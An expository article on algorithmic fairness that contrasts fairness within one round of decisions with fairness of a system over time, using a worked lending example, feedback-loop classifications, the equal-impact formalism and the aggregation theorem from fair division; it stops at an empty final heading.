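# Local and global algorithmic fairness: from a single decision to systems with feedback

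## Fairness in one decision, and what feedback adds

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that make or inform decisions about people do so fairly. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The field grew quickly after 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities consult on bail, sentencing and parole. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the continuing debate among scholars over which of these findings, if either, is relevant to fairness.

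Most of that argument concerns one batch of decisions. An analyst takes a year's defendants or loan applicants, holds everything else fixed, and asks whether the decisions were fair. This is a test of *local fairness*. But courts and banks keep making decisions, and those decisions affect who comes before them next. A standard of *global fairness* judges what all of a system's decisions, taken together over a stated period, do to people. A system can meet either standard and fail the other, so it matters which one a regulator tests.

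### A lender and ten applicants

A hypothetical lender scores applicants from two groups, A and B, and retrains its scoring model every year on the results of its own loans. A *round* is one set of lending decisions, made before their consequences affect the next set. The table below shows the first round, in which the lender has money for six loans. It could either lend to everyone who scores 630 or more, or run a weighted lottery in which the chance of a loan rises steadily with the score. The lender does not know the "would repay" column when it decides.

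| Applicant | Score | Would repay? | Chance of a loan: cut-off | Chance of a loan: lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 720 | yes | 1 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 680 | yes | 1 | 0.8 |
| A3 | 640 | yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| A4 | 600 | no | 0 | 0.4 |
| A5 | 560 | no | 0 | 0.2 |
| B1 | 700 | yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 660 | no | 1 | 0.7 |
| B3 | 640 | no | 1 | 0.6 |
| B4 | 620 | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| B5 | 580 | no | 0 | 0.3 |

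*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups: P(loan | group A) = P(loan | group B), though in practice a small difference is tolerated. The cut-off passes exactly, with three loans out of five in each group. The lottery also passes, because it gives each group three loans on average.

The cut-off still looks wrong for group B. All three of group A's loans go to people who will repay. Two of group B's three go to people who will default, while B4, who would have repaid, gets nothing. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made the general objection that demographic parity allows a decision-maker to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. They proposed *equal opportunity*, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions among qualified people.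 Here that means P(loan | would repay, group A) = P(loan | would repay, group B). Under the cut-off, the rates are three out of three for group A and one out of two for group B, a gap of 50 percentage points. Under the lottery, they are 0.8 and 0.7.

The choice between these measures affects a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to model a lender that profits only where at least 82% of borrowers don't default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the highest possible profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than such applicants of other races. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit and demographic parity 69.8%. Hardt and colleagues thought the lender should bear the cost of poor prediction, because it can pay for better prediction and the applicants can't.

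Neither measure compares one applicant with another. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar chances of each outcome. Someone sets a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are wholly unlike, and the chances that x and y receive may differ by at most d(x, y). Suppose that a gap of 200 points in score makes two applicants wholly unlike. B3 and B4 are 20 points apart, so their distance is 0.1 and their chances of a loan may differ by at most that much. The cut-off breaks this limit by giving one of them a certain loan and the other none. The lottery gives them chances of 0.6 and 0.5, which is just within the limit, and every other pair in the table is within its limit too. This depends on the distance being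 a good one. If the score understates how well people in group B repay, a rule that treats equal scores equally repeats the error. Dwork and colleagues accepted that finding a good distance was among the hardest parts of their scheme, and wanted it to be public and open to revision, perhaps with a regulator setting it.

The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Under the cut-off, four applicants have no chance of a loan. Under the lottery, the worst-off applicant is A5, with a chance of 0.2, so maximin picks the lottery over the cut-off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, uses a stricter version due to García-Soriano and Bonchi, which requires that nobody's chance can be raised without lowering that of someone whose chance is no higher. With six loans and ten applicants, this gives everyone a chance of 0.6, whatever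 their score. The lender would then expect three of its six loans to be repaid, compared with four under the cut-off and 3.8 under the lottery. A chance of a loan may also be the wrong thing to maximise, since A5 will default and may end up worse off for having borrowed.

The maximin criterion comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished it, as a criterion of fair distribution, from the rule of the same name for choosing under uncertainty, so finding the second rule too cautious is not in itself a reason to reject the first. Computer scientists often apply the criterion to groups. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes minimising the largest group error rate instead of equalising error rates. The lender's cut-off misjudges nobody in group A and three of the five people in group B. Misjudging three people in group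 A as well would equalise the rates, but it would help no one, and the minimax criterion would not count it as an improvement. Group averages can also hide how individuals fare. In the lottery, both groups have an average chance of 0.6, so a maximin rule for groups gives no reason to change anything and overlooks A5. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) makes this objection to two maximin measures that other researchers had proposed.

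No lender can satisfy all the main group measures at once, except in special cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at equal rates. The first is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that 70% of the people scored at 70% repay. The second is that repayers have the same average score in each group, and the third is that defaulters do too. Groups A and B repay at 60% and 40%, so only a score that predicts perfectly could meet all three.

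### Open and closed loops

All of these tests take the ten applicants as given and ignore what happens after the lender's decisions. Dwork and colleagues described their own approach as "decidedly 'local'". In engineering terms, the tests treat the lender as an *open loop*, in which applications go in, decisions come out, and the decisions don't affect later applications. In a *closed loop*, decisions change the people or the data that later decisions depend on. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on checking systems while they run, notes that the usual tests assume a stable environment, and that a system's past decisions can shift its future inputs.

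The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use it to describe automated decision-making in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, following earlier work by Roel Dobbe and colleagues. They point out that an open loop is fairly easy to analyse, because anyone who understands each part can work out what the parts do in sequence. This gets much harder once the output feeds back into the system, and researchers resort to simulation for most systems of any complexity.

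Retraining alone does not close the feedback loop. If the lender could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected, its decisions would not affect the data it retrains on. Pagan and colleagues would call this an open-loop system with memory. The real lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, so its decisions affect its later data and close the loop.

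### Five ways back into the system

Pagan and colleagues break an automated decision into stages. In lending, a person applies for a loan. The applicant has a real ability to repay, which the lender can't see, and observable features, such as a credit score. A model uses the features to make a prediction, the lender decides, and later there is an outcome. The decision can change any of these stages except the prediction step, which only applies the model. This gives five feedback loops, and the 24 earlier papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed all fit among them.

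In a *sampling* loop, the pool of applicants changes between rounds. Suppose B4 and B5, who were refused in the first year, don't apply again the next year, and everything else stays the same. Group B now has three applicants and three loans. Equal opportunity, which the cut-off failed by 50 points, is now met at 100% for both groups, because the one person the lender wrongly refused is no longer counted. Demographic parity now fails in the opposite direction, at 100% for group B and 60% for group A, as though the lender had begun to favour group B, even though the same six people have loans as before.

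An *individual* loop changes the person. A courier who gets a loan buys a van, earns more and becomes a better risk, while a courier with the same prospects who is turned down does not. A *feature* loop changes only what the lender can observe. A borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. Refusal can also lower a score. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for simulating such systems before anyone builds them, describes rejected applicants who try other lenders and collect a credit inquiry each time, which lowers their scores further.

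The individual and feature loops are often hard to tell apart in practice, especially when applicants respond deliberately. Someone who opens several credit lines to improve her record changes her features but not her ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call loops that run through such strategic responses "adversarial". The term is harsh, since it also covers a student who learns a college's admission rule and then studies harder.

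The *outcome* loop affects whether the loan is repaid. Suppose the lender considers B4 risky but still lends, at a higher interest rate. The repayments are larger, so B4 is more likely to miss them. If B4 defaults, the default enters the training data and seems to confirm the lender's judgment of people like B4. Pagan and colleagues call this a loop only if the lender uses the outcome again, since otherwise the decision affects only the borrower.

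That leaves the *model* loop, in which the training data change. After the first year under the cut-off, the lender has records of six loans. Group A repaid three out of three and group B one out of three, a gap of 67 percentage points, while the true gap among the ten applicants is 20. When the lender retrains its model, the data include two defaults by people in group B who scored 640 and 660, but nothing on B4, who scored 620 and would have repaid in full. If the lender refuses applicants like B4 again next year, it still won't find out whether they would have repaid.

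Lending can involve all five loops at once, but they are worth separating because they cause different problems. Sampling and model loops make the data unrepresentative, and feature and outcome loops make the measurements poor. Better data collection could in principle help with both problems. The individual loop is harder to fix because the data may already be accurate. If a lender refuses someone in the first year and this leaves her poorer in the third, her low score in the third year is accurate as a prediction, and she no longer counts as qualified under equal opportunity.

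### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

A feedback loop's effect on a gap between groups depends both on where the loop enters and on whether it is reinforcing or balancing. *Reinforcing* feedback amplifies a change, and *balancing* feedback damps it. Engineers also call these positive and negative feedback, but those names cause confusion in discussions of fairness, where people tend to call any loop with bad results a "negative feedback loop".

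Feedback can reinforce a disparity. Suppose a default lowers a credit score by 60 points. The lender achieved demographic parity in the first year by lending to B2 and B3, but both defaulted. In the second year they score 600 and 580, and the same cut-off now approves one person in five from group B but still three in five from group A. B2 and B3 try other lenders, collect inquiries and lose more points, which makes another refusal even more likely. She and colleagues use a similar example to show how a lender that satisfies demographic parity at first can drift away from it.

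For a balancing case, suppose that the score understates how likely group B is to repay, and that the lender makes a few loans below the cut-off each year to see whether they are repaid. The borrowers repay, their scores rise, and the understatement shrinks. Pagan and colleagues found a similar correction in a simulated recommender system, which picks items to show its users. At the start, the system underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new evidence about the users, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had disappeared. The simulation assumed that new measurements were accurate, whereas a lender would have to get such measurements by making loans it expects to lose money on.

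Reinforcing feedback does not always cause unlimited change. The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used have a minimum of 300, so a borrower's score can't keep falling, and limits like this can stabilize a reinforcing loop. For the people affected, where the loop settles matters more than whether it does. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users left the platform when it recommended nothing to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. After 10,000 steps, one group had shrunk from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89, a loss of more than four fifths, and it then stayed at about that size.

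A lender that tests itself every December would notice if it approved one in five applicants from one group and three in five from another. It would be less likely to notice that B4 had stopped applying, or that an early refusal had turned another applicant into a bad risk, because each year's test starts with the people and scores left from the year before. *humancompatible.interconnect* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems over repeated use, distinguishes equal treatment in a single interaction from equal impact over many. If the lender honestly applies one of the measures above and passes every year, it is still an open question whether the system is fair over time.

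## Two standards: fairness in a round and fairness of the system

Let S(t) be the situation when round t begins, meaning who applies and with what scores and records, and let D(t) be the decisions made in that round. A test of local fairness evaluates D(t) and takes S(t) as given, as every test of the lender's first round did. A test of global fairness evaluates the whole series D(1), D(2), …, D(T), including how each round's decisions affected the next situation. For the lender, that would include how the refusal affected B4's later chances.

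Some fairness measures conflict only when judged within a single round. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, proved that certain fairness conditions on a risk score are incompatible, but the theorem applies only where groups repay at different rates. Those rates are fixed within one round, but lending can change them over many rounds. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a paper on the trade-off between fairness and performance, cites work by Somerstep and colleagues showing that the effects of decisions can remove the incompatibility between common fairness measures.

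### What a global claim has to specify

To check whether a lender has been fair over time, we have to specify whose decisions count, over what period, which good is at stake and how to combine the rounds.

Most studies examine the decisions of one organisation, but *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) examines those of every lender in a market. It judges a single firm by equal opportunity and the market by an outcome O = g(D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ), where Dᵢ is the i-th lender's decision about a person and g is the rule that combines all these decisions into a result for that person. One approval is enough if the result is having a loan, but every loan and its repayment matter if the result is a credit score. A fairness claim can also cover many organisations for a short time, such as all the lenders in a town for one month, or one organisation for a long time, such as a single lender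 for twenty years.

The choice of system boundary matters inside an organisation too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a semi-automated recruitment system at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The groups did about equally well overall, but there were substantial disparities at particular stages. An audit of the software alone would have left out the recruiters' decisions.

The choice of good can reverse a judgment about who did better. In the lender's first year under the cut-off, B2 got a loan and defaulted, while B4 got nothing. B2 did better if the good is loans. But if a default lowers a credit score by 60 points, B2 ends the year at 600 while B4 still has 620, so B4 did better in creditworthiness. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) stresses how much the choice of objective affects long-run inequality.

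The period and the method of combining rounds still have to be chosen. Suppose ten people from each group apply every year for four years. The lender approves seven from group A and three from group B in the first year, then six and four, then four and six, and finally three and seven. The gap in approval rates is 40 and then 20 percentage points in group A's favour in the first two years, and 20 and then 40 points in group B's favour in the next two.

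| Way of combining the four years | Gap in approval rates |
| --- | --- |
| Average, letting opposite gaps cancel | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring direction | 30 points |
| Largest gap in any year | 40 points |
| Latest year only | 40 points in favour of group B |
| Discounted average, each year counting half as much as the one before | 21 points in favour of group A |

An auditor who stopped after two years would find an average gap of 30 points in group A's favour, but over four years the average is zero. Letting the gaps cancel makes sense if the same people apply every year and a loan in the fourth year is worth as much to them as a loan in the first. If different people apply, someone from group B whom the lender refused in the first year gains nothing when the lender later favours others from group B. Discounting is common in this research. For example, *Long-term Fairness with Selective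 Labels* (2026) describes work that adds up the unfairness at each step, giving later steps less weight.

A claim about averages must also make clear whether it concerns chances or results. *Algorithmic Fairness* defines one measure using average results, another using the average of the probabilities behind those results, and a third using only the current probability. An applicant with a 0.6 chance of a loan every year for five years has an average chance of 0.6, but she has about a 1% chance of getting no loan in any of those years, which would make her average result 0.

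### Neighbouring distinctions

Individual and group fairness differ in whom they compare, and either can be local or global. An auditor could compare A5 with B5, or group A with group B, in one year or over twenty. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two are compatible in principle and appear to conflict because the measures are applied bluntly. Local and global fairness can conflict even under one measure. In the table above, demographic parity fails in each year but holds over the four years together.

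The distinction between procedure and outcome is also separate from the one between a round and the system. In the US case Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had given all its firefighters the same promotion test, found that pass rates differed sharply by race, and declined to promote on the results for fear of breaking civil-rights law. The equal procedure and the unequal outcomes both belonged to one round. An argument about procedure can also be global. *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) examines Rawls's argument that people can follow just rules in every agreement they make and still, over time, build up inequalities that undermine the freedom and fairness of those agreements. Rawls concluded that society's basic structure needs principles of its own.

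The word "local" has a separate history in political theory. Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) studied how institutions choose students for colleges, patients for transplants, workers for layoffs and men for the army. Pies and Viebranz (2007), in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, quote his definition of the subject as the "decentralized in-kind allocation of scarce goods and necessary burdens". Elster sorted the rules these institutions use into a few families. Some are egalitarian, such as lotteries and rotation, and some depend on time, such as queues and seniority. Others depend on status, such as age or place of residence, or on a person's situation, such as need, past contribution or how much the good would help. Almost every institution combines different kinds of rules.

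*From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) explains that these problems are local in two senses: relatively autonomous institutions solve them separately, and the solutions vary from one sector of society to another. It contrasts local justice with theories of how to design a whole society, such as Rawls's. Neither sense of "local" refers to a single round. A transplant programme is an institution of local justice however long it runs, but its effects on patients over twenty years are still a question of global fairness.

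Das (2021) warns in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that a series of decisions that are each locally just may together create problems for a particular group. According to Pies and Viebranz, Elster observed that nobody coordinates the separate arenas, so a college and a draft board may each turn down or burden the same person without regard to the other. Feedback occurs in these institutions too. The economist Alvin Roth gave an example in his 1993 review of Elster's *Local Justice*. American rules for allocating organs gave priority for time spent on the waiting list, so doctors began listing unborn fetuses to build up waiting time for them. This changed the pool of candidates, and with it the resulting allocation, until the authorities revised the rule.

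"Local" and "global" have an unrelated meaning in federated learning, where several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a model locally fair if it treats groups equally on each client's own data, and globally fair if it does so on all the clients' data together. Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other when the clients' data differ. Both compare groups on a fixed body of data, so a model could meet both tests today and still produce unfair results over ten years of use.

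### Equal treatment and equal impact

*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest formal version of the local and global standards. It calls them "equal treatment" and "equal impact", names taken from American civil-rights law, and defines both for a closed loop. In round k, an AI system sends out a signal π(k), such as a scorecard or a lending decision. Each person i has a private state, such as income, and responds with an action yᵢ(k), such as repaying or not. The response is partly random, with probabilities that depend on the signal. The system then receives the responses, usually aggregated, retrains on them and sends out the next signal.

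Equal treatment concerns one pass around this loop. It requires that the system give everyone the same information and that yᵢ equal the same constant for every person, whatever the initial conditions. This is very strict, because it constrains what people do as well as what the system does. Two borrowers who each have a 90% chance of repaying fail the test if only one of them repays. *humancompatible.interconnect*, a later paper from the same group, requires only that the expected value of yᵢ be the same for everyone. It also presents software for testing such properties.

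Equal impact concerns the long run. For each person i, there must be a number rᵢ such that

lim (k → ∞) [yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)] / (k + 1) = rᵢ

The left-hand side is the limit, as k goes to infinity, of person i's average result over the k + 1 rounds from 0 to k. The definition also requires that this limit not depend on initial conditions and that rᵢ be the same for everyone. As a global claim, equal impact covers one system's decisions over an infinite period, leaves the good open (it is whatever y measures) and combines rounds by a plain average.

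Both standards also have a version that compares people only within a class that shares some non-protected characteristic, such as income. Equal treatment then requires the same result for everyone in the class, and equal impact requires the same long-run average for everyone in it.

### Why the starting point should not matter

The requirement about initial conditions rests on the system being *ergodic*, meaning that its long-run averages settle at values that do not depend on where it started. Suppose a borrower is always either in good standing or excluded. Each year, she has a 10% chance of losing her good standing if she has it, and a 30% chance of gaining it if she doesn't. In the long run she spends 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 75% of her years in good standing, whether she started in good standing or excluded.

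A lender that always renews existing customers' loans and never reconsiders anyone it has refused isn't ergodic. Each applicant's average converges to 1 if the lender accepted them in the first year and to 0 if it refused them, so the first decision determines the long-run result.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition that guarantees ergodicity when people can be in only finitely many states. The states and the possible changes between them form a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow for each change. If a path of arrows leads from every state to every other, the graph is *strongly connected*, and the loop has at least one stable long-run pattern. If it is also possible to get from any state to any other in the same fixed number of steps, the graph's matrix is *primitive*, the long-run pattern is unique, and the system approaches it from any starting point. The lender that never reconsiders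 a refusal fails the condition because no arrow leads from refused to accepted.

For quantities that vary continuously, *humancompatible.interconnect* uses a condition called contraction on average. Applying the same random change to any two starting points must, on average, shrink the distance between them by at least a fixed proportion. If the distance shrinks by a tenth every round, two versions of a borrower's history that start 200 points apart will be about 24 points apart, on average, after 20 rounds.

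Zhou and colleagues introduce their condition on the graph as necessary for equal impact, but their result makes it sufficient for ergodicity. Ergodicity means that each person's average is independent of the start, but different people can still have different averages. Suppose a second borrower also has a 10% chance each year of losing her good standing, but only a 10% chance of regaining it. She will spend half her years in good standing, compared with three quarters for the first borrower. Both histories satisfy the graph condition, and the gap between them is permanent. Anyone who claims equal impact therefore has to show separately that the averages are the same.

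Even ergodicity can be hard to achieve. Zhou and colleagues report earlier work by Fioravanti and others showing that a controller that keeps correcting for accumulated past error can make a system lose ergodicity, even while it steers the behaviour of the population as a whole. A lender would be using this kind of control if it adjusted its approvals every year to make up for all earlier shortfalls against a target. It could hit that target while individuals' outcomes still depended on their starting points.

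### Credit limits and a simulated mortgage market

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference between the standards with a consumer lender that offers up to $50,000 of credit to anyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. The same rule applies to everybody, so this is equal treatment. But $50,000 is half a year's salary for someone earning $100,000 and more than three years' salary for someone earning $15,000. A group with lower incomes is likely to default more often. Since one default ends a person's credit, the lender will refuse more and more of that group over time, and the rule will not have equal impact.

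The lender could instead set each limit at three times the applicant's annual salary. Low earners would get lower limits than high earners, which breaks equal treatment. But they might then be able to repay, build up a credit history and end with results as good as anyone else's. The salary rule does satisfy the version of equal treatment that compares only people with the same income, because they all get the same limit.

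The figures in the example don't quite support the argument. Three times salary is less than $50,000 only for people who earn under about $16,700. Someone who earns $30,000 could borrow $90,000 under the salary rule, so she would be more likely to get into trouble than under the flat $50,000 limit. The argument works with a smaller multiple, such as one times salary, which would let her borrow $30,000.

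To see whether equal impact could emerge in practice, Zhou and colleagues simulated US mortgage lending from 2002 to 2020, with one round a year. They ran five trials, each with 1,000 new households, of which about 124 were Black, 841 white and 36 Asian, in line with 2002 Census figures. Each year they drew every household's income from the Census distribution for that year and race. A mortgage was worth 3.5 times income, at 2.16% interest, and each household also had $10,000 in living costs. The more of its income a household had left after interest and living costs, the more likely it was to repay. The chance of repayment was about 90% at an income of $15,000, over 99% at $30,000, and zero below about $10,800.

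In the first two years, the simulated lender made every household an offer. After that, it fitted a new scorecard each year based on whether a household's income was above $15,000 and how often it had defaulted. Every household that scored above 0.4 got an offer. Over the 19 years, the average default rates of the three racial groups fell and converged, as did those of individual households. Zhou and colleagues concluded that equal impact is possible alongside equal treatment of people with the same income.

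The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion because its set-up largely produced the result. Households drew a new income every year, so nobody stayed poor, and any two households of the same race had the same prospects from the start. A loan or a refusal had no effect on later income, which leaves out the individual feedback loop. The simulation also had no run with a flat $50,000 loan, so it doesn't show that tying loans to income brought the default rates together.

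### Waiting, access and need

The formula for equal impact averages over infinitely many rounds, so a finite delay doesn't affect the result. Suppose a lender refuses the same applicant every year for 40 years and approves her every year after that. Her long-run approval rate is 1, the same as for someone approved from the start, but she would need 360 years of approvals to bring her average so far up to 0.9.

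An auditor also cannot confirm a limit from observation without assumptions about how the system changes. *Algorithmic Fairness* proves this with a simple case. A system that has refused someone in every round so far might refuse for ever, or might switch to approving for ever after the next round, and its record so far is the same either way.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, set two targets. After an initial period, the running average must stay within a range that people will tolerate, such as 0.4 to 0.6. In the limit, it must settle at the value they actually want, such as 0.5. An auditor can detect a breach of the running target because it happens at a definite time. The running target matters to people who face only a few decisions. If a fair coin decides every application, the average will settle at 0.5 in the limit, but after ten applications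 it has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. After 100 applications the chance is under 4%. Cano and colleagues therefore propose a program that overturns some decisions as they are made, with a probability that rises as the average drifts away from the target. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) discusses a periodic alternative, which requires fairness at the end of every block of a set number of decisions.

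Even with a deadline, the average may measure the wrong thing. In the mortgage simulation, Zhou and colleagues tried to equalise default rates, and they counted a default only when a household had received an offer. Two groups can have equal default rates and still have very unequal access to credit. For example, a lender might give mortgages to 90 of 100 applicants from one group and to the 10 safest of 100 applicants from another. If 9 borrowers in the first group and 1 in the second default, both groups have a default rate of 10%.

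Zhou and colleagues' sample scorecard shows how this could happen. It multiplies a household's past default rate by −8.17 and adds 5.77 if its income is above $15,000. A household at or below $15,000 can't score more than zero, so it never reaches the cutoff of 0.4, even if it has never missed a payment. A household above $15,000 gets a mortgage unless it has defaulted on about two thirds or more of its loans. A lender that kept this scorecard would lower the default rate largely by refusing everyone in the lowest income band, and the refused households would then drop out of the measure.

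The general formula allows other choices of good. If yᵢ(j) is 1 when person i gets a loan in round j and 0 otherwise, equal impact requires equal access to loans in the long run. But that version doesn't measure what happens to borrowers afterwards, so a lender could satisfy it by making loans that ruin people.

A requirement of equal averages ignores differences in need, whatever the good is. A hospital that gave everyone the same average number of days in intensive care would treat the healthy and the sick as though they had equal claims. Das sets out three rules that institutions use instead, which can favor different people. Suppose that a hospital can treat one of three patients, and that it rates their health on a scale from 0 to 10. Treatment would take the first from 1 to 3, the second from 4 to 8 and the third from 7 to 9. The hospital would treat the first patient under a rule of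 greatest need, which American homelessness services mostly use to decide whom to house. It would treat the second under a rule of greatest improvement, which doctors use in battlefield triage. It would treat the third under a rule of best final result, which some selective public schools use when they admit children who are already gifted.

The version of equal impact for people who share a characteristic can account for need by requiring equal long-run averages only among people with the same need. But someone has to decide which characteristics define a class, and that decision can allow the inequality that a global standard is supposed to detect. If the classes are income bands, a lender could refuse everyone in the lowest band forever and still meet the standard, since they would all have a long-run average of zero. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that income is closely related to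 race, so a rule that compares people only within income bands could leave a large racial gap in place.

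## Why fair decisions need not add up to a fair total

A system can be fair locally but not globally even without feedback, when nothing it decides in one round affects who applies in the next, what they earn or what their records contain. The rounds are then separate decisions about the same people, and whether fair rounds add up to a fair total depends on the standard of fairness. A standard has the *aggregation property* if meeting it in every part guarantees meeting it in the whole. Equal division has this property, because if everyone gets the same amount in each round, everyone ends with the same total. The requirement that a risk score mean the same thing in each group has it too, since a score that meets it in January and again in February meets it for the two months together. Proportional division, Rawls's difference principle and demographic parity do not have it.

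### Dividing a good among people with claims

The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to a particular person to give them some of the good, and it might come from a need or a promise. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a claim to 10 units of a good, but there are only 10 units, so each gets 5. Then another 10 units turn up, and this time Ann has a claim to 10 and Bob has none, so Ann gets them all. Ann now has 15 units and Bob has 5. But if we add up the claims before dividing, Ann has a claim to 20 units and Bob to 10, so proportional division of the 20 units gives Ann 13.3 and Bob 6.7.

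Both rounds were divided correctly, but reaching the pooled answer would require a mistake in at least one of them. If the first round is split 5–5, Bob needs 1.7 of the second 10 units, to which he has no claim. If he instead gets 6.7 units in the first round, Ann gets only 3.3, although their claims in that round are equal.

Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, proved that no non-trivial theory of fairness guarantees aggregation, so the problem isn't limited to proportional division. They presented this as a fact that any theory of fairness must take into account, not as a criticism of any one theory. A "theory of fairness" here means a rule for dividing an amount among people whose claims add up to at least that amount, without giving anyone more than their claim or giving out more than there is. A rule is *trivial* if it gives everyone nothing in every case. The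 trivial rule does aggregate, because shares of zero always add up to zero.

The notation (10; 10, 0) means that there are 10 units to divide, Ann claims 10 and Bob claims 0. For the proof, suppose that some rule always aggregates.

1. Take (10; 10, 10), which is the sum of (10; 0, 10) and (0; 10, 0). Ann gets nothing in (10; 0, 10), because she has no claim. She gets nothing in (0; 10, 0), because there is nothing to divide. Since the rule aggregates, she gets nothing in (10; 10, 10).
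2. Now take (10; 10, 0), where Ann is the only claimant. Adding (0; 0, 10) to it gives (10; 10, 10). Ann gets nothing in (10; 10, 10), by step 1, so she must get nothing in (10; 10, 0) as well.

The rule gives Ann none of the 10 units, although nobody else has a claim to them. The same two steps work for any amounts and for two or more people, because we can always add an empty pot on which somebody else has a large claim. The rule therefore gives everyone nothing in every case. *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018) contains a similar proof, but its last step splits off a case with money and no claims, which the paper's own definition excludes. Adding the empty pot avoids that problem.

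Equal shares give the same totals whether the rounds are divided separately or pooled. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because equal shares ignore claims and would give Bob half of the second 10 units. Other rules that respect claims do fail to add up, though not always in the same cases. The *equal-losses* rule makes everyone fall short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody can lose more than their whole claim. In the example above, it gives 15 and 5 both ways. But suppose the first round has 2 units, and Ann claims 10 and Bob 2. Their losses must total 10, and Bob can lose only 2, so Ann gets both units. If a second round has 10 units and each claims 10, each gets 5, so the totals are 7 for Ann and 5 for Bob. Pooling the rounds gives 12 units against claims of 20 and 12, so each loses 10, leaving Ann with 10 and Bob with 2.

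Wintein and Heilmann reject Paseau and Saunders's conclusion on two grounds. One is that a division can be described by something other than claims. In their example, John owes Ann £80 and Bob £40 but has only £60. If John paid Bob in full, £20 would be left, so Ann is sure of £20. If he paid Ann as much as he could, nothing would be left, so Bob is sure of nothing. A *cooperative game* records these guaranteed amounts for every person and every group. A person's *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the average amount their arrival adds to the group's guaranteed amount, taken over every order in which people could arrive. Ann adds £20 if she comes first and £60 if she comes second, so she gets £40, and Bob gets £20.

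Jack owes Ann £40 and Bob £80 but has only £90. The same method gives Ann £25 and Bob £65, bringing their totals to £65 and £85. Adding the guaranteed amounts in the two games and then applying the Shapley value gives the same totals, and Wintein and Heilmann show that the two approaches always match.

This doesn't refute the theorem about claims, because the two methods add up different things. Adding the debts means Ann and Bob are each owed £120 with £150 to divide, so any sensible rule for claims would give them £75 each. Adding the guaranteed amounts gives Bob £50 and Ann £30. Wintein and Heilmann also report that no method based on these games, including the Shapley value, reproduces proportional division, so someone who agrees with Broome that fairness is proportional can't accept this solution.

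Wintein and Heilmann's other reason is that the pooled case may not be a real division problem. Suppose John owes Ann £120 and has £30, while Jack owes Bob £120 and has £60. Ann recovers 25% of her money and Bob 50%. Wintein and Heilmann consider this neither fair nor unfair, because Ann and Bob were never competing for the same money. Paseau and Saunders had anticipated this reply. They found it intuitively unfair for people with equally strong claims to do unequally well, and noted that Broome had said to whom a claim is due but not that any particular person must meet it. They added that John and Jack could be the same person. Wintein and Heilmann answer that even one debtor can have two separate pots of money, and that a claim on one isn't a claim on the other.

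The proof partly supports their answer, since its second step relies on counting Bob's claim on an empty pot against Ann's claim on a full one. But whether the pots are separate depends on the institution. A welfare office that shares out one annual budget in twelve monthly rounds has a single pot, divided by month only for administrative convenience. An applicant who does badly over the year can reasonably ask why her claims should not count together. Two banks that never share funds are much more like John and Jack. So the theorem matters most where one organisation controls all the rounds and could therefore change the total.

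Specialists in fair division have mostly not treated the result as alarming. Wintein and Heilmann cite economists who had proved it by 2001. Those economists describe aggregation as a guarantee that two procedures agree, and do not call it a requirement of fairness. According to *Fairness and Fair Division* (2022), the theories in philosophy and economics treat fairness as a "substantive, local, and objective concept".

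### The difference principle, one round at a time

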